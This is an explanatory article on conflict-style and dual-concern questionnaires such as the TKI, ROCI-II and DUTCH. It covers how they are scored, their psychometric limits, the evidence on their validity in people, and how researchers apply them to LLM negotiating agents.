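# Conflict-style and dual-concern questionnaires applied to AI negotiating agents

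## What are conflict-style instruments, and why apply them to AI agents?

A conflict-style instrument is a questionnaire about what a person usually does when their wishes clash with someone else's. Respondents read short statements, for example about putting an issue off or getting every concern into the open, and mark those that fit them. Their answers produce a profile across five conflict styles: competing, collaborating, compromising, avoiding and accommodating. The best known is the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (TKI), in which respondents choose one statement from each of 30 pairs. The styles are called "modes" in the literature on the TKI. It first appeared in 1974, and trainers still use it in courses on teamwork and management.

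Researchers have begun to apply the same five categories to AI systems that bargain with people or with each other. This is a fairly natural choice, since these systems now make offers and concessions in ordinary English. Whether the categories fit is harder to say and depends partly on what psychologists designed them to describe in people.

### Two axes and five styles

Every style has a position on two axes, assertiveness and cooperativeness. *Tool 37*, a Wageningen University guide for people who run meetings between groups with different interests, gives the TKI's definitions. Assertiveness is the extent to which someone tries to satisfy their own concerns, and cooperativeness is the extent to which they try to satisfy the other person's. Other theorists label the axes "concern for self" and "concern for other".

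De Dreu (2014), a psychologist who studies negotiation, offers a convenient case. A landowner with a few acres in an expensive part of town meets the owner of a chain of luxury hotels, who is looking for somewhere to build. The landowner wants a high price and the hotel owner a low one. Suppose the landowner has asked for four million and the hotel owner has offered three. The landowner's next line could express any of the five styles:

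- Competing (high assertiveness, low cooperativeness): "The price is four million, and I have another buyer coming on Thursday."
- Accommodating (low assertiveness, high cooperativeness): "If three million is what you can manage, I'll take three."
- Avoiding (low on both): "I'd rather not talk about money today. Call me after the summer."
- Compromising (middling on both): "You said three, I said four. Make it three and a half and we're done."
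- Collaborating (high on both): "I'm afraid of a claim over the soil ten years from now, and you're afraid of opening late. Take that risk off my hands and you can start digging in March."

Combining the two axes into a single line from selfish to generous would hide the difference between a collaborator and an avoider. Both would sit in the middle, although the collaborator works hard for both parties and the avoider for neither. Shearman (2004), in *A Test of the Dual Concern Theory and Power Differential Effect*, notes that Kenneth Thomas, one of the TKI's two creators, warned in 1976 against combining the axes. Shearman also cites two studies from the 1990s that found almost no correlation between the two concerns.

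### From the managerial grid to the dual-concern model

The plane comes from a theory of supervision. In 1964 the management theorists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton published a "managerial grid" that rated managers from 1 to 9 on both concern for production and concern for people. They named five of the 81 possible positions: the four corners and the centre. They also applied the scheme to conflicts between people. *A measure of styles of handling interpersonal conflict* (Rahim, 1983) lists their five types of conflict handling as problem-solving, smoothing, forcing, withdrawal and sharing.

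Blake and Mouton's own measure gave respondents five statements, one for each style, and asked them to pick the one most like them. Later versions asked them to rank all five. Kilmann's *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* says Thomas was dissatisfied with the measure because its wording made collaborating sound ideal and avoiding sound feeble. Kilmann reports that more than 90% of managers ranked themselves highest on collaborating and lowest on avoiding, while their subordinates experienced them very differently. He is describing the origins of his own product, but the problem is a familiar one in self-report, which is what respondents say about their own tendencies.

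Thomas had already recast the grid's axes as assertiveness and cooperativeness. He and Kilmann then wrote pairs of statements meant to sound equally respectable, so that people couldn't choose an answer to look good. Xicom, a New York publishing company, published the result as a sixteen-page booklet. Afzalur Rahim instead built a separate rating scale for each style and tested the scales on a national sample of American executives. His questionnaire is called the Rahim Organizational Conflict Inventory-II (ROCI-II). The separate ROCI-I measures how much conflict there is in an organization, not how people handle it. The Dutch Test for Conflict Handling (DUTCH) also uses ratings.

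Meanwhile, the social psychologist Dean Pruitt was studying negotiation itself. His *Strategic Choice in Negotiation* (1983) described four strategies: problem solving, contending, yielding and inaction. It attributed the choice among them to the relative strength of a negotiator's concern for their own outcome and for the other party's. Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin developed this "dual-concern model" in their 1986 book *Social Conflict*, and most later negotiation research that mentions two concerns derives from it. The models' terms correspond as follows.

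| TKI | Blake and Mouton | ROCI-II | Pruitt | DUTCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | Forcing | Dominating | Contending | Forcing |
| Collaborating | Problem-solving | Integrating | Problem solving | Problem solving |
| Compromising | Sharing | Compromising | No separate strategy | Compromising (longer version only) |
| Avoiding | Withdrawal | Avoiding | Inaction | Avoiding |
| Accommodating | Smoothing | Obliging | Yielding | Yielding |

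### Habit and motive

The meaning of the axes changed from one scheme to the next, although the table's rows make the schemes look equivalent and researchers often treat them that way. In the TKI, assertiveness describes behavior, specifically how far someone tries to get what they want. Concern for self is a motive that may or may not lead to such behavior.

Kilmann writes that people habitually use some conflict modes more than others, and that he and Thomas set out to measure this habit with the TKI. The dual-concern model is a theory about causes. It predicts what negotiators will do from how much they care about each side's outcome, which can change from one day to the next. According to De Dreu, self-concern rises when negotiators set themselves ambitious goals, have good alternatives or must answer to people they represent. Other-concern rises when they expect to meet the other party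 again or feel empathy for them. So the model would predict that a landowner whose TKI profile shows a habit of giving way might still compete over a particular plot if two more bidders were waiting and the landowner had to answer to a family trust.

Besides motive, Pruitt's explanation includes how negotiators judge a strategy's feasibility and drawbacks. A landowner who cares a great deal about both parties may therefore give up on problem solving if the hotel owner will discuss only price. The other side's conduct can matter even more directly. Rhoades and Carnevale (1999), in *The Behavioral Context of Strategic Choice in Negotiation*, found that under most conditions a tendency to match the opponent explained people's choices better than their motives did.

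The schemes also differ on compromise. In the TKI it is a full style with its own score, at the centre of the plane. Pruitt and Rubin saw no need for a separate style. As Shearman reports their argument, what looks like compromise is either a half-hearted or failed attempt at problem solving, or the result of both sides yielding. On this view, the landowner ends up at "three and a half and we're done" after failing to find anything better, or after each party has given some ground. Pruitt later softened this position. In 1993, he and Peter Carnevale derived compromise from high concern for the other combined with moderate concern for oneself, which moves it off-centre, towards accommodating. The DUTCH has one version with compromising and one without.

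If Pruitt and Rubin were right, a coder who sorts transcripts into the five conflict styles and labels a midpoint offer "compromising" has described the offer but learned little about what the negotiator was trying to do.

### Fixed sums and joint value

Whether compromise is second best depends on what the parties are negotiating about. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation* defines a distributive negotiation as one in which the available value is essentially fixed and one party gains at the other's expense. A negotiation only over the price of the land is distributive, because every extra dollar for the landowner is a dollar less for the hotel owner.

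When a negotiation covers more issues, the joint value of the agreement, meaning the sum of what it is worth to everyone, can change. In De Dreu's example, the landowner cares most about avoiding long-term risk, while the hotel owner cares most about a quick deal. In an invented scoring of this example, freedom from risk is worth 8 points to the landowner and 2 to the hotel owner, while control of the handover date is worth 2 to the landowner and 8 to the hotel owner. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points and the joint value is 10. If the hotel owner takes on all the risk and gets the date they want, each gets 8 points and the joint value is 16. Negotiation researchers call it "logrolling" when each side concedes on what matters less to it and holds firm on what matters more.

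The same arithmetic explains why collaborating, in the dual-concern model, requires high concern for both oneself and the other party. A landowner with no concern for the hotel owner has little reason to find out how much the date matters to the hotel owner. A landowner with no concern for their own interests gives way on risk as well, so the trade never happens. Collaborating therefore includes holding firm on the right issue, not just being pleasant. De Dreu also describes a common obstacle, the "fixed-pie perception". Negotiators who know nothing of the other side's priorities assume they are the same as their own, so they haggle over shares and never look for a trade.

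When two agents divide a single sum, every agreement has the same total, so collaboration can show in their tone but not in their joint result. To tell from the outcome whether the agents created value, a researcher needs a task with several issues that the two sides value differently.

### Language-model agents at the table

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that gives it a goal, lets it take actions and feeds the results back to it. A negotiating agent's actions may be limited to sending a message, making an offer, accepting or walking away. Its instructions typically set out its role, how much each issue is worth to it and the worst deal it may accept.

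*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces negotiating software back to the 1990s, when computer scientists wrote explicit formulas that calculated an agent's next offer from a deadline and the opponent's behaviour. Anyone who wanted to know how tough such an agent was could look up the parameter. An LLM agent has no such parameter, so an observer has to infer its bargaining style from what it writes and does. That style comes from its training, its instructions and the conversation so far. Psychologists are in roughly the same position with people, which partly explains why their questionnaires look useful here.

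There is also a practical reason to apply these instruments to AI agents, since someone who lets an agent negotiate the sale of their house would want to know whether it tends to give in. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews work in which models negotiate several issues over many rounds and infer the other side's undisclosed priorities. Some of these systems advise a human negotiator or coach one afterwards, and others negotiate in the person's place. In one experiment with more than 200 participants, people preferred an adviser that left them in control, but got better outcomes when they let the model negotiate for them. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) predicts that direct bargaining between buyers' and sellers' agents may soon be widespread.

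Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, also see agents as a research tool, because negotiation theory is hard to test on people. People interpret the same instruction differently, drift in response to the other party, and rarely manage to be very warm and very firm at once. Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance to chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100 on each, and running thousands of pairings. Warmth stands in for concern for the other and dominance for concern for self, so their map is close to the dual-concern plane, but with continuous scales instead of five categories.

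### Four uses of the categories

"Applying conflict styles to AI" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for another.

A researcher can ask the model about itself, by giving it the TKI or inviting it to describe how it handles disagreement. The answer is a description of conduct, which may not match the conduct itself. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) shows this difficulty in a related case that did not involve the TKI. Agents in repeated multi-party negotiations declared how much weight they gave various criteria in judging whom to trust. Compromise received the second-largest share in every model, between 16.5% and 34.7% of the declared weight. The paper treats these figures as what agents report considering, and does not infer that the criteria determine the judgements.

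Researchers can label a model's conflict style from its answers, without asking it to describe itself. For *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), a test built on Indonesia's state philosophy, researchers collected free-form answers to value dilemmas and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort them into the five TKI styles. Human answers were spread fairly evenly across the styles, with collaborating the most common. For most of the language models, collaborating made up the great majority of answers, often above 75%. These labels apply to proposed resolutions of written dilemmas, where nobody was pushing back and the writer had nothing at stake, which limits any comparison with Blake and Mouton's managers.

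Instructing a model to use a conflict style makes the style an input rather than an output. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) assigned the five styles to simulated parties in mediated disputes. Satisfaction averaged 57.71 when parties were instructed to collaborate and 49.63 when they were instructed to avoid. The instruction had an effect, but this kind of result doesn't show how the same model behaves without it. *Deal Me Maybe* similarly assigns emotions to its agents, and treats them as experimental conditions without making claims about the model's internal state.

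The most ambitious use of these instruments is to explain behavior, for example by saying that an agent gave way because it has an accommodating style. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a case that could be explained this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had to divide camping supplies with the leader of another group, and the goal was the highest combined score for both groups. It found the best possible split, worth 39 points, but accepted the other leader's 37-point version after a threat to walk away. The paper describes this pattern, in ordinary English, as both avoiding conflict and accommodating a teammate, but in the TKI avoiding and accommodating are separate styles, the first low in cooperativeness and the second high. The agent may also have accepted simply because 37 points was better than no deal, if the threat was real. Support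 for the style explanation would require showing that the same agent gives way in other conflicts, including some where holding firm doesn't risk losing the deal.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) cautions that a model's ability to describe something relevant to a task, such as what the other party wants, does not show that the model can use it over a series of moves. The same caution applies to conflict styles. A model may describe itself as a collaborator and write answers that a classifier labels collaborating because its training favours agreeable language, which need not affect its offers. Obedience to an instruction can also mislead. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that the warmth or dominance an agent displays does not necessarily correspond to the stable dispositions of a human negotiator. Each use of conflict styles therefore needs its own check. A self-description needs comparison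 with the model's later behaviour, and a label with the moves and payoffs behind the words. An assigned style has to show in the agent's concessions as well as its vocabulary, and an explanation has to predict behaviour in a conflict the researcher has not yet seen.

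## How are the questionnaires scored, and what can the scores not show?

### Counting choices on the TKI

Each of the TKI's 30 pairs contains statements for two different styles, and the respondent picks whichever fits better. The score for each style is the number of times the respondent picked one of its statements. An invented pair for the landowner might be "I explain again why my price is right" and "I suggest a price between the two". The first would add a point to competing and the second a point to compromising.

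The TKI pairs each of its five styles with every other style three times, as Johnson, Thompson and Anderson (2014) explain in *Technical Brief for the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*, a report from the test's publisher. Each style therefore appears in 12 pairs, and its score can run from 0 to 12. Each of the 30 pairs yields one point, so the five scores always add up to 30 and average 6.

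Kilmann, in *FAQs About the TKI Assessment*, justifies this design by arguing that people can't use two styles at once. The test makes them choose one, as they must in a real conflict. He adds that some statements recur in several pairs. A respondent who likes the wording of one of these statements may therefore give its style several points.

The publisher then converts each raw score to a percentile. The comparison group is 8,000 full-time employees in the United States. Schaubhut (2007) selected them from an archive of nearly 60,000 completed tests for an earlier *Technical Brief for the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*. Scores in the top quarter count as high, those in the middle half as medium and the rest as low. The conversion makes a large difference because employees choose some styles much more often than others. A raw score of 6 is at the 69th percentile for competing but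 only at the 27th for compromising.

### Pairing statements that sound equally good

Thomas and Kilmann had people rate the desirability of each statement on a nine-point scale, then paired statements with similar ratings so that the two would sound equally respectable.

To check the result, they correlated the difference between the two statements' desirability ratings in each pair with the share of people who chose the first statement. The correlation was 0.21, so desirability explained about 4% of the variation in choices. Johnson and colleagues report equivalent correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 for older conflict questionnaires. A second check, on the average scores of the five styles, gave a correlation of 0.41. Squaring this gives 17%, the figure Kilmann reports for the desirability bias that remains in the TKI. The 0.41 was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because,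 with only five data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant.

The match also depends on the wording and on who judges it. Johnson and colleagues repeated the first check on 12 translations and found no significant effect of desirability in nine, but in the Simplified Chinese version desirability explained 35% of the variation.

A language model might also disagree with the original raters about which statements sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) addressed this problem for a personality questionnaire in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the statements, then built 30 pairs in which the ratings differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. A conflict questionnaire for AI agents could use the same procedure.

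### Three artificial respondents

Three respondents with very simple habits show what the counting does. None of them needs to know anything about conflict.

The first chooses at random. Each style appears in 12 pairs and wins each with a probability of one half, so its expected score is 6. The variance is 12 × ½ × ½ = 3, and the standard deviation is about 1.7. A single random run therefore rarely gives five similar scores. On average the highest is about 8 and the lowest about 4, a gap wide enough to be mistaken for a real preference among styles. The norms also make random respondents more likely to be rated high on some styles than on others. A "high" score starts at 7 for competing and at 10 for compromising, so a random respondent has a 39% chance of a high competing score and only a 2% chance of a high compromising score.

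Averaging many random runs brings every style back to 6. But the publisher's online report lists the styles by percentile, and on Schaubhut's norms a raw score of 6 across the board produces this order:

| Style | Raw score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6 | 69 |
| Accommodating | 6 | 62 |
| Avoiding | 6 | 49 |
| Collaborating | 6 | 41 |
| Compromising | 6 | 27 |

Anyone who read only the headline percentile result would mistake a model with no preferences for a competitor. Studies of AI agents should therefore report raw scores, with or without percentiles.

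The second respondent picks the collaborating statement whenever there is one, which gives 12 points for collaborating. It must still answer the other 18 pairs, so the other four styles share 18 points, an average of 4.5 each. If the respondent flips a coin for those pairs, its expected competing score is close to the median of the American employees. It may never compete in practice, but it gets those points because it had to say whether competing describes it better than avoiding, accommodating or compromising does.

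The third always chooses option A, whatever the statements say. Its score for each style is the number of pairs in which that style's statement comes first, so the answer key determines the whole profile. When Johnson and colleagues cleaned their data, they removed people who gave the same response throughout or finished in three minutes or less. The time limit doesn't help with a language model, which can finish in seconds. A better check is to give the test a second time with A and B swapped. If a style's statement came first in five pairs, this respondent scores 5 for that style on the first run and 7 on the second. Every style averages 6 over the two runs, so the apparent profile disappears.

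### What a fixed total hides

The five scores must add up to 30, so a respondent can raise one only by lowering another. Such scores, called ipsative, rank a respondent's tendencies against each other but don't measure how strong any of them is.

This rule alone creates correlations between the styles. The total never varies, so its variance is zero. The variance of a total equals the variances of its parts plus their covariances, with each pair of parts counted twice. If all five scores have the same variance *v* and their average correlation is *r*, then

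5*v* + 20*rv* = 0, so *r* = −0.25.

The same thing happens with the random respondent. In three pairs, it chooses between competing and accommodating, so a point for one is a point lost to the other. Across many random runs, the two scores therefore correlate at −0.25, even though the respondent has no preference.

Human scores don't have exactly equal variances. In Schaubhut's data, the variance is about 7.8 for competing and 4.8 for compromising. The scoring therefore forces competing to correlate with the other styles at about −0.31 on average, and compromising at about −0.23, when the other styles are weighted by how much their scores spread. The scoring alone would produce most of a −0.3 correlation between competing and accommodating, which a researcher might otherwise take as evidence that the two styles are at opposite corners of the dual-concern plane.

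Factor analysis has the same problem. It estimates a few underlying dimensions that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Suppose some agents were readier than others to engage in conflict of any kind. With a fixed total, their five scores couldn't all be higher, so this tendency couldn't appear. The analysis would instead produce oppositions between scores, some of which result from the fixed total. One score is also redundant, because it can be calculated from the other four. Partly for this reason, Johnson and colleagues did not calculate Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistently a scale's items go together.

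Comparing models is even harder. Suppose we could measure the real strength of two agents' tendencies on a scale from 0 to 100, and each agent always chose the statement for its stronger tendency.

| | Competing | Collaborating | Compromising | Avoiding | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, real strength | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Agent 2, real strength | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
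| TKI score of either agent | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose Agent 1 pushes hard for its own aims and seldom backs down, while Agent 2 does a little of everything and has hardly any preference. If both rank the five conflict modes in the same order, their TKI profiles are identical, because any respondent with a strict order of preference scores 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0. Repeating the test could help if the agents' answers vary from run to run, since Agent 2 would often switch between statements that fit it almost equally well. Repetition would still not show that Agent 1's assertive tendencies are about three times as strong as Agent 2's.

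A change in one tendency can also look like a change in all of them. For example, a developer might take a model that always picks the accommodating statement and train it until it never does. Its accommodating score would fall from 12 to 0, and each of the other four styles would gain three points, even if the model's choices among those four stayed the same. Comparing the scores before and after would suggest that the training had also made the model more competitive and more avoidant.

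None of this matters much for the purpose Kilmann describes. A ranking of their own habits is enough for someone on a management course who wants to know which ones to watch, but it is less useful to a person choosing between two agents to sell a house. Percentiles don't solve the problem, because they compare respondents with each other, and Okada and colleagues point out that scores with a constant total don't support such comparisons.

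Kilmann's premise that people use one style at a time also fits some negotiations poorly. For example, a landowner may refuse to carry the soil risk and concede on the handover date in the same sentence.

### What rating scales repair and let in

Scores for the five styles on the ROCI-II don't have to add up to a fixed total. Respondents rate 28 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The scoring key for the *Rahim Organizational Conflict Inventory–II, Form A* assigns seven statements to collaborating, six each to accommodating and avoiding, five to competing and four to compromising. Each style's score is the average of its ratings, so styles with more statements don't automatically score higher. Form A covers conflicts with a supervisor, Form B conflicts with subordinates and Form C conflicts with peers. The instructions for all three are to recall as many recent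 conflicts as possible, which a model in a fresh conversation can't do unless someone supplies a record of them.

The version of the DUTCH that includes compromising has 20 statements, four for each style. The scale measures frequency instead of agreement. In *Self-Assessment* (2024), a DUTCH handout from Texas A&M University, the five options run from "not at all" to "almost always".

On either questionnaire, Agent 1 and Agent 2 could get quite different profiles, and an agent could raise its collaborating score without lowering any other. The correlations between styles are also free to be positive, negative or zero. The artificial respondents come out differently too:

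| Respondent | TKI | ROCI-II |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | About 6 on each style | About 3 on each style |
| Endorses only collaborating | 12, with 18 points spread over the rest | 5, with 1 on each of the rest |
| Always gives the same answer | Whatever the answer key produces | The same score on every style |

The last row shows the main weakness of rating scales. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on all five styles, even though this means claiming both to give in and to stand firm. The ROCI-II key has no reverse-scored statements to expose this habit. For example, agreeing with a reverse-scored "I never give way" would lower the accommodating score. Random answers also make scores vary more on the shorter scales, with a standard deviation of about 0.53 for the seven collaborating statements and 0.71 for the four compromising ones.

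Rating scales also let respondents flatter themselves, since they can give every attractive statement a 5. *Validity of self-reported conflict handling preferences and the role of self-enhancement* (Johnson and Hall, 2018) found that people did this to some extent on the DUTCH.

Subtracting each respondent's own average from their five scores removes the effect of agreeing with everything, but it also hides vigorous use of all five styles. Both kinds of respondent get 0 on every style. The corrected scores also add up to zero for everyone, so they are ipsative again and the average correlation of −0.25 returns.

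An older questionnaire by J. Hall is a partial compromise between the two formats. As Thomas and Kilmann (1978) describe it in *Comparison of Four Instruments Measuring Conflict Behavior*, respondents rate five statements at a time from 1 to 10 but may not give two of them the same number. Even a respondent who agrees as strongly as possible with all five must answer 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, which ranks the statements. Someone who agrees less strongly can answer 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the scores still show how the two respondents differ in overall agreement.

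### Recovering levels from choices

Another remedy is to keep the forced choices but change the scoring. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's tendencies from the probability of each answer. In Okada and colleagues' version, each statement has an unobserved appeal to the respondent, equal to the strength of the tendency it describes multiplied by how closely the statement reflects that tendency. The choice between two statements depends on the difference in their appeal. Respondents also indicate on a seven-point scale how much better one statement fits than the other, which retains some of the intensity that the TKI discards.

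Okada and colleagues had nine language models answer as 50 invented people with known personalities. Telling the models to make a good impression shifted their scores much less when they compared matched statements than when they rated the same statements. The comparisons recovered the personalities somewhat less accurately, but they also produced half as many answers.

This scoring might not help the TKI as much. Suppose all five of an agent's tendencies become stronger by the same amount *c*. If the two statements in a pair reflect their styles with strengths *a* and *b*, the difference in their appeal changes by (*a* − *b*)*c*. When *a* and *b* are equal, the difference stays the same, and the agent's choices don't reflect the increase. The personality questionnaire mixes statements that count towards a trait with statements that count against it, so *a* and *b* can have opposite signs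 and *a* − *b* can be large. Every TKI statement counts towards its style, so new scoring would probably give only a weak estimate of an agent's overall level. Estimating how closely each statement reflects its style would also require answers from many respondents, or from one model in many roles.

### One name for different contents

Even a perfect scoring method would not settle what the statements are about. In *Measuring Conflict Management Styles*, Ben‐Yoav and Banai found moderately low agreement between the TKI and the ROCI-II, which may be partly due to differences in wording.

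Four of the five competing statements on the ROCI-II are about using influence, authority, expertise or power, and only one is about being firm. A negotiating agent with no authority over anyone could truthfully disagree with most of the five and get a low competing score, even if it refused every concession.

The compromising scale varies even more between questionnaires. Thomas and Kilmann compared the wording of the older questionnaires with their own and found that seven of Hall's 12 compromising statements are about pressing one's concerns but stopping short of giving offence. Eight of the TKI's 12 are about seeking a middle position, and the other four are about exchanging concessions. But logrolling also involves exchanging concessions, and it is how the landowner and the hotel owner raised their joint value from 10 to 16. An agent that is good at finding such trades could sincerely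 choose those four statements and move its profile towards compromising, although its behaviour counts as collaborating in the dual-concern model.

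## How well do the questionnaires predict what people do?

Anyone who hires a negotiator based on a TKI profile assumes that the profile will still be accurate next month, and that it describes how the person behaves as well as how they see themselves. Psychologists have tested both assumptions on people and found more support for the first. Their results are the natural comparison for AI agents, because even if a model's answers match its behaviour poorly, the match may be no worse than it is for people.

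### Repeating the test

Thomas and Kilmann gave 86 management students at the University of Pittsburgh the TKI and three older conflict questionnaires, then repeated all four after four weeks. For the 76 students with both sets of scores, they correlated the first and second scores for each style. The correlations averaged 0.64 for the TKI, 0.55 for J. Hall's questionnaire, 0.50 for a set of 25 proverbs and 0.39 for Blake and Mouton's five statements. Blake and Mouton's statement on compromise had a correlation of only 0.14. Thomas and Kilmann thought it was too abstract, and it also covered two things at once.

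The first two columns of figures below are for the TKI only. Internal consistency is measured with Cronbach's alpha, which Thomas and Kilmann calculated, but it is hard to interpret because the TKI's scores always add up to the same total.

| Style | Retest correlation | Internal consistency | Correlation with Hall's scale | The same, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
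| Collaborating | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Compromising | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Avoiding | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Accommodating | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

With a retest correlation of 0.61, a person's competing score can change a lot between two sittings. The score has a variance of about 7.8 among the 8,000 employees in Schaubhut's sample. If the students' correlation also holds for employees, the difference between sittings has a variance of 2 × 7.8 × (1 − 0.61) = 6.1, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Roughly three in ten people would then score at least three points higher or lower the second time. For someone who first scored 5, at the 57th percentile, a three-point change would mean moving to either the 87th percentile or the 20th.

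This much noise limits prediction but doesn't rule it out. In the standard theory of test scores, a test's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A reliability of 0.64 therefore allows correlations of up to 0.8, far above any in the table's last two columns.

### Agreement with other questionnaires

The TKI and Hall's questionnaire have statistically significant but weak correlations on all five styles, partly because both tests are noisy. The last column shows what each correlation would be, by estimate, if both tests were perfectly repeatable. Each estimate is the original correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two retest correlations. Even after this correction, the two collaborating scales share only about 14% of their variation (0.38 squared).

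Agreement with the other two questionnaires was less consistent. The TKI's competing score correlated at 0.59 with Blake and Mouton's statement, but its compromising score had almost no correlation with the proverbs about compromise (0.02). Thomas and Kilmann attributed some of the disagreement to differences in what the items describe. On accommodating, for example, Hall's statements are about protecting the relationship, the proverbs are about gentleness, and the TKI's statements are about satisfying the other person's concerns. A soft-spoken landowner who never lowers the price could answer both honestly and score high on the proverbs but low on the TKI.

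Researchers have also compared conflict styles with personality, usually with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and distress). Tehrani and Yamini (2020) pooled 20 studies with 5,337 participants in *Personality traits and Conflict resolution styles*. Extraverts scored higher on competing, collaborating and compromising. More neurotic people scored higher on avoiding and lower on collaborating. Agreeable people scored lower on competing and higher on the other four styles. The correlations are modest, at most about 0.36, so no trait accounts for more than about 13% of the variation in a style. Tehrani and Yamini found little sign that missing small studies had distorted the results.

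Agreeable people report more avoiding, which is hard to reconcile with the two axes. Competing and avoiding are both low in cooperativeness, so if agreeableness amounted to concern for other people, agreeable people should report less of both. They may see putting off a quarrel as considerate, in which case "avoiding" on a questionnaire covers both indifference and tact.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Personality and Preferred Conflict Style* (Dunaetz, 2018) reports an analysis, written ten years earlier, of only six studies. It links collaborating to extraversion, agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness. Extraversion and openness predicted competing in younger adults, while low agreeableness predicted it in older ones. Since personality scores usually come from self-report too, correlations like these mostly show that people describe themselves consistently and can't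 show whether the descriptions are accurate.

### Agreement with other people

Researchers can check self-ratings against ratings by teammates or opponents. Ben‐Yoav and Banai asked 133 business undergraduates to rate their own conflict styles and those of all their teammates during a business simulation game, using both the TKI and the ROCI-II. Self-ratings agreed better with teammates' ratings on the TKI for competing and avoiding, and on the ROCI-II for collaborating and compromising. The ROCI-II's scales were also more internally consistent. Neither questionnaire was better overall, so the choice depends on which styles a researcher most needs to measure.

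To validate the DUTCH, De Dreu and colleagues had 78 psychology students negotiate, then compared the students' self-reports with their opponents' reports and with observers' ratings of their behaviour (*A theory-based measure of conflict management strategies in the workplace*, 2001). The three sources converged substantially for collaborating, competing and accommodating, but not for avoiding, which may be hard to see. If a landowner says nothing about the soil risk, opponents and observers can't tell whether the landowner is dodging the subject, saving it for later or unaware of it.

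This is the most encouraging human result for self-report, but opponents and observers could judge only the negotiation they took part in or watched. If the students' self-reports were also about that negotiation, the result shows that people can recognise how they have just behaved, which is easier than predicting how they will behave next time.

The same paper reports two larger studies, one of 308 employees and one of 2,403 professionals. Both used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers group together as the test's designers intended. The four-style version of the DUTCH did well with the employees, as did the five-style version with the professionals. This analysis compares answers only with other answers, so it doesn't show whether they predict what people do.

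### From answers to conduct

Johnson and Hall compared DUTCH scores with people's choices in written scenarios and their behavior in a role-played conflict. In the first two studies, with 117 and 116 participants, people completed the DUTCH and chose responses to nine short descriptions of conflicts (vignettes). DUTCH scores predicted four of the five styles in these choices. In the fourth study, with 68 participants, they predicted three.

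In the third study, Johnson and Hall had 56 pairs of people complete the DUTCH and act out a conflict. Scores on the competing scale, which the DUTCH calls forcing, predicted how people behaved, but scores for collaborating, compromising, avoiding and accommodating did not reliably do so. This is the closest human counterpart to giving an AI agent a questionnaire and then watching it negotiate. If an agent's answers predicted only its competing, they would be about as predictive as the answers of the people in this study.

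Competing may have been the exception because a negotiator can do it without the other party's cooperation. A landowner can keep repeating "four million" whatever the hotel owner does, but can trade risk for speed only if the hotel owner will discuss both. Styles that depend on cooperation should therefore be harder to predict from one person's answers. Rhoades and Carnevale found that the tendency to match an opponent was stronger than motive under most conditions, which would further weaken the link between answers and behavior.

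The role-play study was also small, so it is better evidence against strong links than against weak ones. If its 112 participants are treated as independent, it had about a 56% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about a 90% chance of detecting one of 0.3. The real chances were probably lower because partners in a conversation influence each other.

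In their fourth study, Johnson and Hall examined whether people describe themselves too flatteringly. Participants answered the two written measures for themselves and also as either a typical or an ideal person would. They rated themselves as more constructive and less destructive than a typical person, but less constructive than an ideal one. However, people's tendency to give answers that make a good impression, known as social desirability, was generally unrelated to their answers about conflict.

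A bias that everyone shares equally doesn't make a questionnaire less predictive. If every respondent adds half a point to their collaborating score, their ranking stays the same, and so does the correlation with conduct. Inflation would weaken the correlation only if some people inflated more than others, so shared self-flattery is a poor explanation for the role-play result. It does make a single score harder to interpret, since a 4 out of 5 for collaborating may be roughly what everyone claims.

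The questionnaires have a somewhat better record with everyday conflicts. Davis, Schoenfeld and Flores (2018), in *Predicting conflict acts using behavior and style measures*, asked college students, and a friend of each, to complete two questionnaires about the student, one on conflict style and one focused on behaviour. The students and friends also reported which of various conflict actions had occurred over 60 days. Both questionnaires were related to these reports, whether the student or the friend gave the ratings, but the behaviour-focused questionnaire was more strongly related to them once the analysis separated the two questionnaires' contributions.

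Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the reports relied on memory, and someone who thinks of themselves as a peacemaker may forget times they shouted. The finding still suggests that asking the landowner how often they have walked out of a meeting may be more informative than asking whether they generally dislike unpleasantness.

### Testing the theory without the questionnaires

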